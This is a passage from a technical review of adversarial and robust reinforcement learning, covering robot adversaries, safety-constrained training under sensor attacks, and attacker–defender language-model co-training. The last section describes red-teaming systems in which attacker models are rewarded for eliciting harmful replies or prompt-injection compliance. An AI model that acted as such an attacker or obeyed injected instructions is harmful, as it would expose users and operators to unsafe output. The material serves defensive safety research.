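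Giving the adversary more steps provides the same information more slowly. With a step size of 0.1, ten adversary steps from the same position bring $y$ to −0.30, so the agent's ordinary gradient points in the right direction but is 30% as large as the Stackelberg gradient. After 25 steps, the ordinary gradient is 86% as large. Once the adversary reaches its best reply, $\partial f/\partial y$ is zero and the two gradients are equal. In a game that is not zero-sum, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, the gradients can differ even at the adversary's best reply, because that reply does not usually minimise the agent's return.

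If the objective doesn't penalise the adversary's effort, its curvature $\partial^2 f/\partial y^2$ can be zero, and the formula divides by zero. Implementations therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature. For $f = xy$, this changes the agent's gradient to $y - x/\lambda$. The second term damps the rotation as a reference penalty of strength $1/\lambda$ on the agent would, but it pulls the agent towards the true equilibrium, wherever that is. When $\lambda$ is large, the gradient is close to the ordinary one.

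Huang and colleagues tested the learning rule separately from the objective by changing only the rule and keeping $\alpha = 0.5$ on the lander. The Stackelberg gradient gave steadier training and less variation than one or three ordinary adversary updates per agent update.

### The hopper comparison

*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the Stackelberg gradient to MADDPG, a method in which several agents share a critic. The first test used two carts with balancing poles, joined by a spring, where each cart tries to unbalance the other. With the ordinary gradient, a cart limited to 30% of its opponent's force did much worse than its opponent. When the weaker cart was the leader, the two were about equal, with an average score of 4.6 in games where single scores ranged from −852 to 751. The leader's gradient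 can therefore sometimes compensate for a strong opponent without limiting that opponent further.

They then trained hoppers against an adversary that pushed the foot with at most 0.001 newtons. They used PPO with ten adversary updates for each agent update as an alternative to the Stackelberg gradient. The table gives average scores over 20 seeds, with standard deviations.

| Test disturbance | MADDPG, ordinary gradient | MADDPG, Stackelberg gradient | PPO | PPO, ten adversary updates |
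|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from training | 1,602 ± 753 | 5,114 ± 3,333 | 474 ± 91 | 522 ± 147 |
| None | 2,437 ± 2,266 | 5,415 ± 3,731 | 496 ± 102 | 510 ± 85 |
| Random, up to 0.1 N | 2,424 ± 2,178 | 5,463 ± 3,576 | 486 ± 76 | 531 ± 101 |
| Random, up to 10 N | 1,991 ± 2,085 | 4,928 ± 3,588 | 474 ± 81 | 540 ± 151 |

Against the adversary, the Stackelberg gradient's score was 3.2 times as high as the ordinary gradient's. Yang and colleagues call this a 319% improvement, but the increase is 219%. The score was also 2.2 times as high with no disturbance, so much of the benefit came from better hopping in general. Compared with no disturbance, random forces of up to 10 newtons reduced the average score by 9% with the Stackelberg gradient and by 18% with the ordinary one.

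Yang and colleagues conclude that the Stackelberg gradient works better than giving the adversary more steps, but the table compares the two remedies on different base algorithms, and both PPO versions scored only about 500 even without disturbances. A fairer test would give the MADDPG adversary ten updates. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which this approach did better with 25 follower updates for each leader update.

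The leader's update takes about 7.5 times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, but training takes only about twice as long because most of the time is spent on simulation. As with CoPO, the agent's update requires access to the adversary's parameters.

### ERNIE and teams of agents

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, use the Stackelberg idea for agents that cooperate, such as traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. In their method, ERNIE, the adversary does not try to lower the return. It looks for a small error $\delta$ in an agent's observation $o$ that changes the agent's behaviour as much as possible, and training penalises that change:

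$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\,\pi(o)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, for example by KL divergence. Engineers must choose the penalty's weight, the error limit $\epsilon$ and the number of gradient steps the adversary takes to find $\delta$. Bukharin and colleagues found that the penalty made agents more robust but could destabilise training. The full method therefore treats $\delta$ as a function of the policy's weights and includes that dependence in the policy's gradient.

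The table shows average rewards for traffic control, where numbers closer to zero are better. COMA and QCOMBO are the underlying learning algorithms. All agents trained on a two-by-two grid of junctions.

| Algorithm and test | No penalty | Penalty, ordinary gradient | Penalty, Stackelberg gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA, training conditions | −94 | −83 | −78 |
| COMA, slight sensor noise | −108 | −85 | −86 |
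| COMA, strong sensor noise | −113 | −101 | −102 |
| COMA, changed car speed | −108 | −92 | −92 |
| COMA, 4×4 grid | −384 | −369 | −394 |
| COMA, 6×6 grid | −331 | −319 | −337 |
| QCOMBO, 4×4 grid | −402 | −221 | −217 |
| QCOMBO, 6×6 grid | −321 | −213 | −153 |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty. The Stackelberg gradient clearly helped only with QCOMBO on the largest grid, and with COMA it did worse than no penalty on both larger grids. The evidence that it stabilises training is therefore weaker here than in the lander experiment.

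### Attacks stronger than the training budget

If the adversary is limited, the agent may learn only the defences that work against weak attacks. For example, a walker can lean into a gentle push but has to step to withstand a hard one. If the adversary never pushes hard enough during training to make leaning fail, the walker has no reason to learn to step.

The best evidence against this objection comes from a maze in which Reddi and colleagues trained a quadruped to walk through wind. The QARL agent learned to anchor one leg while moving the others, and it still reached its goal when they made the wind four times as strong as in training. The method that raised the force as the agent progressed sometimes managed this too, but the others never did. However, Reddi and colleagues only scaled up the existing wind. A new adversary trained at the higher limit might have found a different weakness.

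Yang and colleagues tested with random pushes of 10,000 times the training force. A random push rarely comes at the worst moment, and successive random pushes partly cancel, so this result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a deliberate attack of the same size.

Training with a larger budget doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger attacks either. The lander's adversary could delay commands by up to ten steps during training, but every method scored poorly at delays of five or more, possibly because those delays made the lander too hard to fly. An agent can withstand attacks stronger than its training budget or fail against weaker ones, so finding its limit requires testing it at several attack strengths.

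### When to raise, hold or lower the budget

A fixed budget is the easiest to explain and test, so it makes sense to try one first. If no single value both challenges the agent and lets it learn, a schedule is the next option. The following procedure combines QARL's return floor with the oracle of Huang and colleagues. The percentages are starting points, and no one has shown that they are best.

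1. **Start without an adversary.** Train the agent until its return levels off, and save the policy. Suppose the return is 250.
2. **Find the first budget.** Freeze the agent and train adversaries at about 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the target force. Start with the largest force that leaves the return above a floor of, say, 60% of the original, or 150 here.
3. **Train on a range of forces.** Draw each episode's limit from between zero and the current budget, so that the agent keeps practising against weak pushes and normal conditions.
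4. **Raise the budget by about a quarter** when a newly trained adversary leaves the return clearly above the floor and the return without an adversary is still within 5% of its original value. If returns have a standard deviation of 50, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9, so the new adversary should leave the agent with at least 168.
5. **Hold the budget** while the agent is still improving. It should also stay where it is if new adversaries do much more damage than the current one, because the agent has then learned to resist only one opponent.
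6. **Lower the budget** to the previous level if the return stays below the floor for several evaluations, or if the agent's advantages shrink towards zero. If the return without an adversary has fallen too, go back to the policy saved at that level.
7. **Check whether the level is solvable** after two failures at the same budget. Freeze the adversary and train a separate agent against it. If that agent succeeds, try smaller increases. If it fails after a long run, the budget is probably beyond what this robot can withstand, and the last level that worked should be the final one.
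8. **Test beyond the final budget.** Train new adversaries against the frozen agent at 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 times the final force, and report the return at each.

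## Training an agent to keep a safety limit while under attack

An agent that has to respect a safety limit during an attack trains with both an adversary and a Lagrange multiplier. All three learners share one objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi,\nu) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi,\nu)-d\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\nu$ the adversary's policy, $J_r$ the expected return, $J_c$ the expected safety cost, $d$ the limit on that cost and $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier. In this formulation, the adversary attacks the whole Lagrangian. It could instead attack only the return or only the cost, and each choice produces a different agent.

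### What the adversary attacks

Suppose a walking robot has to cross a room and may touch a hazard at most 10 times. An adversary can push it backwards, sideways into the hazard, or diagonally. The last three columns give the value of the Lagrangian, which the adversary tries to minimise.

| Push | Return | Contacts | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 60 | 5 | 65 | 67.5 | 75 |
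| Sideways | 90 | 25 | 75 | 67.5 | 45 |
| Diagonal | 75 | 18 | 67 | 63 | 51 |

An adversary that attacks the return always pushes backwards, so the robot gets little practice near the hazard. An adversary that attacks the cost always pushes sideways, so the robot learns to stay clear of the hazard but may be easy to stall. An adversary that attacks the Lagrangian pushes backwards when λ is below about 1.15, diagonally when λ is between about 1.15 and 2.14, and sideways when λ is higher.

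This last choice can leave training stuck. If training starts at λ = 1, the adversary pushes backwards, the robot makes only 5 contacts, and the multiplier falls to zero because the limit is not broken. At λ = 0, the adversary gains nothing by causing contacts. The adversary and the multiplier both minimise the same objective, and neither can now lower it alone, but switching to a sideways push and λ = 3 together would lower it from 60 to 45. Starting with a high multiplier helps to avoid this.

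The safety requirement is usually stricter than any of these objectives. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the environment can be any in a stated set, and the cost must stay within its limit even in the worst one. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that the return and the cost can have different worst cases. In the example, the worst return is 60 and the worst cost is 25, but no single push causes both. At λ = 1.5, combining the two separate worst cases gives a Lagrangian of 37.5, while the single adversary lowers it only to 63.

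They also prove that policy gradients can get stuck on this problem, even when the multiplier has its correct value. The gradient of the return comes from one environment and the gradient of the cost from another, and the two can cancel at a suboptimal policy. In their example, which uses only two environments, that policy falls short of the best one by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. With a discount factor of 0.99 this is 18.6, on a scale where a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

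Kitamura and colleagues' alternative follows one gradient at a time, that of the objective or the constraint, whichever is further from its target. They have since withdrawn their proof that this finds a near-optimal policy. They add in an erratum that finding one is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist.

### Bossens's two algorithms

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar developed the robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG), which lets the adversary change the probabilities of moving between states. For each state and action, the sizes of these changes can total at most $\alpha$. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of being upright after a step and a 10% chance of being on the floor, and these outcomes have values of 50 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the adversary can subtract 0.2 from the probability of being upright and add 0.2 to the probability of being on the floor,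 which lowers the expected value from 45 to 35.

RCPG finds the worst change by sorting the possible next states by value and shifting probability to the lowest. If two states have nearly equal values, a small correction to the critic can swap their order, and all the shifted probability jumps from one to the other. In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) adds that the agent faces the full attack from its first episode, and that RCPG attacks either the return or the cost but never both.

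Both of his algorithms attack the Lagrangian. The first, RCPG with Robust Lagrangian, keeps the sorting method but sorts states by $V - \lambda C$, their value minus $\lambda$ times their expected cost. The second, Adversarial RCPG, replaces the sorting with a neural network that outputs the transition probabilities. The network starts from the estimated probabilities and gradually worsens them by gradient descent. A second multiplier penalises it for exceeding $\alpha$, so this version has two multipliers to keep stable.

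Bossens tested the algorithms on managing an inventory and on crossing two small grids with costly cells. After training, he changed the customer demand or the grid's dynamics. The score was the return minus 500 for every unit of cost above the limit.

| Test | No multiplier, no adversary | Multiplier only | RCPG, attacks return | RCPG, attacks cost | RCPG, attacks Lagrangian | Adversarial RCPG |
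|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −28,092 | −3,977 | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 | −3,059 |
| Grid 1, unreliable moves | −9,444 | −134 | −4,826 | −200 | −191 | −77 |
| Grid 1, altered moves | −8,686 | −124 | −4,751 | −735 | −274 | −72 |
| Grid 2, unreliable moves | −512 | −259 | −276 | −31 | −317 | −48 |
| Grid 2, worst-case moves | −2,396 | −1,682 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 | −1,437 |

Adversarial RCPG came first or second in every test. On the first grid, training against an adversary that attacked only the return worked far worse than training with no adversary. An agent trained against an adversary that attacked only the cost stayed safe when moves were unreliable, but never found the goal. On the second grid, where avoiding costly cells was harder than reaching the goal, training against the cost-only adversary worked best.

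The size of the budget probably explains some of the instability. Bossens set $\alpha$ from the amount of data, so that four times as many visits to a state halve $\alpha$. On the first grid, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.25 to 0.7, and the sorting versions oscillated during training while Adversarial RCPG improved smoothly. On the second grid, $\alpha$ was at most 0.085, and all the versions trained about equally smoothly. So replacing the sorting with an adversary that learns gradually seems to matter mainly when the adversary is strong.

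A follow-up, *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), also trains the policy and the adversary on the Lagrangian. It proves that the number of samples needed to reach an average regret of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the regret takes eight times as many samples. This may not conflict with the NP-hardness result, because the problem with one adversary attacking the Lagrangian is different from the problem with separate worst cases for return and cost.

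### Attacks that raise the reward

When an agent has a safety limit, an attack can do harm by raising the agent's return. The walker from the first section has a fast gait with return 100 and cost 12, and a careful gait with return 96 and cost 9. If its cost limit is 10 and it can choose between the gaits at random, its best policy is to use the fast gait a third of the time, for a return of 97.3 and a cost of exactly 10. A false sensor reading that makes it use the fast gait more often raises the return and breaks the limit.

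Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that any policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy must be unsafe, because otherwise it would be the best safe policy. They therefore propose an attacker that maximises the agent's reward, as well as one that maximises its cost. The reward-maximising attack is hard to notice because someone who monitors only the return sees nothing wrong.

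Li and colleagues argue that robustness to false readings need not reduce ordinary performance, provided the false readings never change which action is best. But their result does not account for a safety limit. An agent that already uses its whole cost allowance needs a margin to stay safe under attack, and keeping that margin usually lowers its return.

### TCRL and attacks that build up

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study sensor errors that grow from step to step. A false position signal, for example, might drift a little further each time, so that no single reading looks suspicious. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

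$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert$$

If the error starts at zero, with $\bar\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it can reach 0.07 after five steps and 0.36 after ten. The usual limit $\epsilon$ on the total size of the error still applies.

TCRL does not train an adversary. It changes what the cost critic learns to predict. An ordinary critic adds the cost of the current step to the predicted cost of the agent's next action, whereas TCRL's critic uses the most costly action that any false reading within $\epsilon$ could cause:

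$$\text{target} = c + \gamma \max_{a'\in\Omega(s')} Q_c(s',a')$$

where $\Omega(s')$ is the set of those actions. Suppose the current step costs 1 and the intended next action leads to a future cost of 2, but a false reading could cause an action that leads to 8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 8.92 instead of 2.98. To find $\Omega$, TCRL uses convex relaxation, a technique that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs.

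The published loss function takes a minimum over $\Omega$ where the definition takes a maximum. Training on the minimum would make the critic underestimate the harm attacks can do, so anyone who reimplements the method should use the maximum. $\Omega$ does not depend on the error at the previous step, so the estimate covers sudden attacks as well as gradual ones.

Xu and colleagues use PPO and a PID multiplier with gains of 0.1, 0.005 and 0.002 to keep this worst-case cost within its limit. Two more constraints, each with its own multiplier, are meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict. They limit how strongly successive rewards correlate and how fast the distribution of recent rewards changes.

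In the experiments, a ball and a car had to follow a circle or run between two boundaries without entering unsafe areas. The table gives the average reward under the gradual attack, with the safety cost in brackets. Every method in the table uses the same PID multiplier.

| Task | No robust training | Trained with random noise | Trained against a cost attacker | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 631 (75.4) | 600 (72.8) | 522 (25.3) | 709 (3.8) |
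| Ball, run | 1,058 (241.5) | 1,044 (140.4) | 962 (29.3) | 1,155 (1.6) |
| Car, circle | 151 (2.7) | 150 (38.4) | 116 (2.8) | 177 (2.4) |
| Car, run | 684 (30.8) | 670 (34.5) | 598 (0.4) | 900 (0.2) |

TCRL has the lowest cost and the highest reward on every task. Its clearest safety gains are on the two ball tasks. On the car's circle task, the difference in cost between TCRL and the agent with no robust training is much smaller than the spread. The claim in the paper's introduction that TCRL reduces cost by up to 190.77 times comes from the car's running task, where the costs compared are 34.5 and 0.18. TCRL's cost on that task is only half that of the strongest alternative.

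An attacker that maximised cost, with no link between steps, damaged TCRL's safety more than the gradual attack did on all four tasks, although the gradual attack was described as worst-case. The cost-maximising attacker raised the cost on the ball's circle task to 15.6. TCRL's reward was also higher under the gradual attack than with no attack, by 18% on the car's running task, although the attack was supposed to lower it. The gradual attacker minimised the reward minus a fixed weight below 1 times the cost, so it was a Lagrangian attacker with a constant multiplier. Testing whether an agent keeps a safety limit requires at least one attacker that only maximises cost.

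Robust training also had a price. With no attack, TCRL earned 7% to 17% less than the agent with no robust training.

### Which ablations separate the constraint from the attack

The first two columns of Bossens's results show the effect of the multiplier alone, because neither run had an adversary. With unreliable moves on the first grid, adding the multiplier improved the score from −9,444 to −134, and adding the learned adversary improved it to −77. On the second grid, the corresponding scores were −512, −259 and −48. The multiplier therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on the first grid and about half on the second. However, the score subtracts 500 per unit of violation, which heavily favours the multiplier, and no run had an adversary without the multiplier.

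Xu and colleagues kept a multiplier in every run, so their ablations test other parts of the method. Removing the worst-case cost function raised the cost from 3.8 to 17.5 on the ball's circle task and from 0.2 to 20.5 on the car's running task. Removing the two reward constraints lowered the reward on all four tasks, by 8% to 29%, and brought the cost to zero on two of them. The reward constraints thus seem to recover some of the reward lost by using the worst-case cost function, while making the agent slightly less safe on those two tasks.

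### Penalising sensitivity to false readings

Training can also penalise an agent for reacting to small errors in its observations, as ERNIE does. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to do this. Suppose an error of size $\epsilon$ changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. Then a single false reading raises the expected future cost by at most

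$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step and $p_s$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state next. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $C_m = 1$, $p_s = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 2. If $p_s$ is at most 0.1 everywhere, their bound for an attack at every step is 983 above the limit, even though the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. The bound is useless as a guarantee, but it does suggest that lowering $L$ should help.

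State-adversarial PPO, or SA-PPO, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds this penalty to PPO's loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\lVert\tilde s - s\rVert\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

For each recorded state, the program estimates how far any allowed false reading could move the policy, and training penalises the average of those distances. The penalty uses states the agent has already visited, so it needs no additional episodes or second learner.

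Suppose a walker's average torque is 5 times its sensor reading, and the torque has a standard deviation of 0.5. A sensor error of 0.1 moves the average by 0.5, which gives a KL divergence of 0.5. Reducing the factor from 5 to 1 cuts the divergence to 0.02. Increasing the standard deviation to 2.5 also cuts it to 0.02, but leaves the average torque just as sensitive to the error. If engineers deploy the average action without the randomness, the larger standard deviation gives no protection, so they should check the standard deviation as well as the penalty.

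### Turning the penalty into a constraint

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (September 2026) treat an attack as if it were a policy update. The agent under attack behaves like a different policy, so the bounds of Achiam and colleagues on the difference between two policies apply to it. They prove that the return lost to the worst attack is at most

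$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst attack and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. This corrects an error in the constant that SA-PPO's developers gave, although at $\gamma = 0.99$ the correction is only about 1%. It also replaces the maximum over states with an average, which is what the software computes. Li and colleagues, by contrast, argue that training has to reduce the largest divergence in any state, because ordinary averages leave weak points for an attacker.

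Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other penalties. Radial scores the policy as if an attack had lowered the probability of its good actions and raised that of its bad ones. WocaR-RL favours actions that still lead to a good return under attack. Each bound contains the original penalty plus SA-PPO's, and Andam and colleagues give this as the reason the combinations work well.

This is convincing for Radial, where the first term estimates the loss from states the agent visits when nobody attacks it, and SA-PPO's term covers the error that arises when an attack leads it to other states. The WocaR-RL bound, however, is only a rearrangement of the SA-PPO bound. Its first term equals minus the loss, so if $B$ is the SA-PPO bound, the new bound is $2B$ minus the loss. The loss is within that bound exactly when it is at most $B$, so the new bound gives no separate reason to combine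 WocaR-RL with SA-PPO.

A penalty with a fixed weight is a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. Andam and colleagues let the multiplier adjust. Two of their methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, require that an attack reduce the return by at most a fraction $\eta$ of its current value. A third, RaC-Mono, requires that the return under the worst attack not fall from one update to the next. All three constrain return under attack, so an engineer who must also limit hazard contacts needs another multiplier for that limit.

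Meeting the bound would guarantee that the constraint holds, but the bound is very strict. Suppose rewards average 5 per step and never exceed 10, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.2$. The discounted return is 500, so an attack may lower the return by at most 100, and the average distance may be at most 0.0005. If the policy can't bring the distance that low, the multiplier will keep rising and work more like a preset schedule than a feedback controller. Plotting the multiplier would show whether this happens. The software also estimates $R_{\max}$ from each batch and leaves out a term for the change between updates, so the formal guarantee no longer applies exactly.

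Andam and colleagues tested each method on each of three simulated robots against 2,328 attackers trained with different algorithms and settings. The table gives the lowest average return across three families of attack, with the return under no attack in brackets.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty, fixed weight | 3,796 (4,903) | 1,129 (3,555) | 401 (6,129) |
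| RaC-SA | 4,802 (4,983) | 1,074 (2,276) | 3,866 (5,763) |
| Radial | 4,028 (4,054) | 859 (3,487) | 543 (3,114) |
| Radial with SA penalty | 4,614 (5,272) | 1,054 (2,877) | 3,977 (4,588) |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 (5,903) | 1,487 (2,617) | 4,644 (5,585) |
| WocaR-RL | −89 (5,666) | 596 (3,317) | 185 (6,403) |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,397 (4,786) | 1,151 (3,147) | 4,444 (4,800) |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 (5,335) | 1,157 (2,782) | 1,603 (4,434) |

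Adding the SA penalty improved both Radial and WocaR-RL on every robot, often greatly. The evidence that adjusting the multiplier helps is more mixed. The constrained version did clearly better than the matching fixed-weight method with the SA penalty in five of nine cases, clearly worse in two, and nearly the same in the other two.

Each entry comes from one agent, which Andam and colleagues chose for its performance under attack after searching over settings. The results therefore show what each method can achieve with careful tuning, but not how reliably it trains. The tolerance $\eta$ also needs tuning. Under one family of attacks, RaC-Radial scored 888 on the half-cheetah at a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 at 20%, while RaC-SA scored 4,858 on the walker at 10% and 1,679 at 50%.

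### How fast each learner should move

The multiplier should learn more slowly than both the policy and the adversary. Its cost estimates are of little use until the other two have responded to its last change, and with a Lagrangian attack, every change also alters the adversary's objective. In the example with the three pushes, a multiplier that swings between 1 and 3 would keep making the adversary switch between pushing backwards and pushing sideways.

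This conflicts with the advice to give a PID multiplier a strong proportional term. A possible compromise is to give the policy the full multiplier and the adversary a smoothed copy, but none of these papers tests it.

| Learner | Starting speed | Order of freezing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Same learning rate as the policy; more steps per turn only if the policy survives a long attack | First | Bossens used equal rates; the linear-quadratic proof of Zhang, Hu and Başar trains the adversary fully before each agent step |
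| Multiplier | A tenth of the policy's learning rate, with one update per batch | Second, at its recent average | Bossens's best rates had this ratio; Andam and colleagues update it once per batch |
| Policy | The reference for the other two | Last | Its critics should keep up with it, so they may need more updates |

If the run diverges, freezing the adversary first leaves an ordinary constrained problem. If training then settles, the adversary was too fast or too strong, and it can return with a lower learning rate or a smaller budget. If the cost still swings, freezing the multiplier as well leaves a policy learning a fixed reward in a fixed environment. If training still fails, the problem is in the policy's updates or its critics. When the only symptom is a regular swing in the cost, freezing the multiplier first is quicker, as described earlier.

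The evidence for the learning rates is modest. Bossens chose 0.001 for the policy and adversary and 0.0001 for the multipliers. Each was the lowest value he tried, so even slower learning might have worked better. He notes that these rates only loosely match the theory of learning at two speeds, which requires the ratio between the faster and slower rates to keep growing, while his stayed at ten. The rates also have different units, so a task with costs in the hundreds may need a much smaller rate for the multiplier. The order of freezing has no direct experimental support. It is based on the reasoning that components should be frozen one at a time, starting with the one that changes the problem for the other two.

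## Co-training attacker and defender language models

Attacker and defender language models train much as the walker and its adversary do, but a judge decides who won, and either player can lose the ability to write sensible text. Four systems released since 2025 train both sides together. Their papers all report stable training, but two disagree about whether the popular algorithm GRPO can achieve it.

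### Who learns, and for what reward

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten version. A classifier checks whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender is rewarded for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Both roles also receive a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker receives some reward for keeping the request's original intent.

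In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present AdvGame, which uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't also be a safe defender. They also reject the zero-sum reward, because it would let the attacker win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor safe. Their attacker instead wins when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. A judge picks the better of two attempts rather than scoring each one.

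Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft present AdvGRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). AdvGRPO also uses two models, which alternate every 10 steps. GPT-4.1 grades each reply from 0 to 1 on how far it serves the harmful goal. The attacker earns that grade plus a smaller reward for the quality of its prompt, and the defender earns 1 minus the grade. Half of the requests the defender receives are harmless ones that the attacker does not alter, and the defender earns reward for answering them helpfully.

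*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's much larger system, which trains one attacker against many defenders. The work mostly concerns prompt injection, in which untrusted text such as a web page contains instructions aimed at the model reading it. The attacker earns reward for a valid, successful attack, and each defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

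| System | Who learns | Constraint | Reported stability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | KL penalty on each token; clipped updates; optional supervised loss | Defender improves steadily as the attacker's success falls | Curves averaged over three runs |
| AdvGame | Two models | KL penalty on each; averaged models write the training data | Stable with preference losses, unstable with GRPO | Curves, and one score per variant |
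| AdvGRPO | Two models in turn | KL penalty on each; clipped updates | Stable in all four variants | Three seeds per variant |
| GPT-Red | One attacker, many defenders | Limits on what the attacker may edit | "Healthy and stable" | Curves, and tests between saved checkpoints |

### How the penalties work

Self-RedTeam trains with REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO that has no critic. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward $R$ before calculating the advantage at token $t$ (a token is a word or fragment of a word):

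$$A_t = R - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and each probability depends on the text so far. The program then normalises the advantages for each role separately by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this critical for a shared model.

Suppose, for example, that a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the attacker wins 20% of the time. If the attacker's and defender's scores are normalised together, an attacker's win has an advantage of 1 and its loss −1, so most of its attempts push the shared weights away from attacking. If they are normalised separately, a win has an advantage of 2 and a loss −0.5, so the attacker's average advantage is zero.

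GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also has no critic. It makes several attempts at the same request and compares each attempt's reward with the group's mean, measured in standard deviations. If one attempt in eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight fail, the group provides no gradient. AdvGRPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_t \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{t}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right]$$

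where the sums run over all $N$ tokens in the batch, $\rho_t$ is the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, and $\hat A$ is the normalised advantage. The first part is PPO's clipped objective with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The second estimates the KL divergence from the tokens the model happened to write. For the walker that bends its knee with probability 0.9 instead of the reference's 0.5, the bracket is 0.14 when it bends and 2.39 when it doesn't. The average over the walker's own choices is 0.368, the divergence from the first section.

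AdvGRPO normalises the attacker's two grades separately before combining them. If the attack grade varies by only 0.03 within a group while the prompt grade varies by 0.3, a plain weighted sum would depend mostly on the prompt grade, even though that grade has half the weight. Separate normalisation, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call GDPO, gives the attack grade twice the influence of the prompt grade, in line with their weights.

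AdvGame's main version builds the penalty into a preference loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a winning reply $y_w$ and a losing reply $y_l$ to the same prompt, the defender's loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

AdvGame uses $\beta = 0.1$, which permits large changes in the odds between two replies. If the judge prefers one reply 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when those odds have moved by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Over a 200-token reply, that is only about a 12% change in the odds at each token.

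Wallace and colleagues mention no KL penalty when describing the self-play algorithm or the final training run, and they do not name the reinforcement learning algorithm. They do limit the attacker, which may change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files and receives no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. GPT-Red is therefore evidence about budgets and populations of opponents, but not about reference penalties.

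### A unique equilibrium that training may not reach

The KL penalties give AdvGame exactly one Nash equilibrium if each policy is a table with a separate entry for every prompt and reply. With the penalty, the defender has exactly one best mix of replies to each prompt. The attacker decides how often a prompt appears but not which mix is best, so the defender's best table is the same against every attacker. Against that defender, the attacker also has exactly one best table.

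If the defender kept a separate table of reply probabilities for each prompt, it could find its part of the equilibrium without reacting to the attacker, and training would not cycle. A neural network shares its weights between prompts, so training on one prompt also changes the replies to others. The defender's best weights therefore depend on which prompts the attacker sends. The tabular result also depends on adjusting the probabilities directly, as does the guarantee for magnetic mirror descent.

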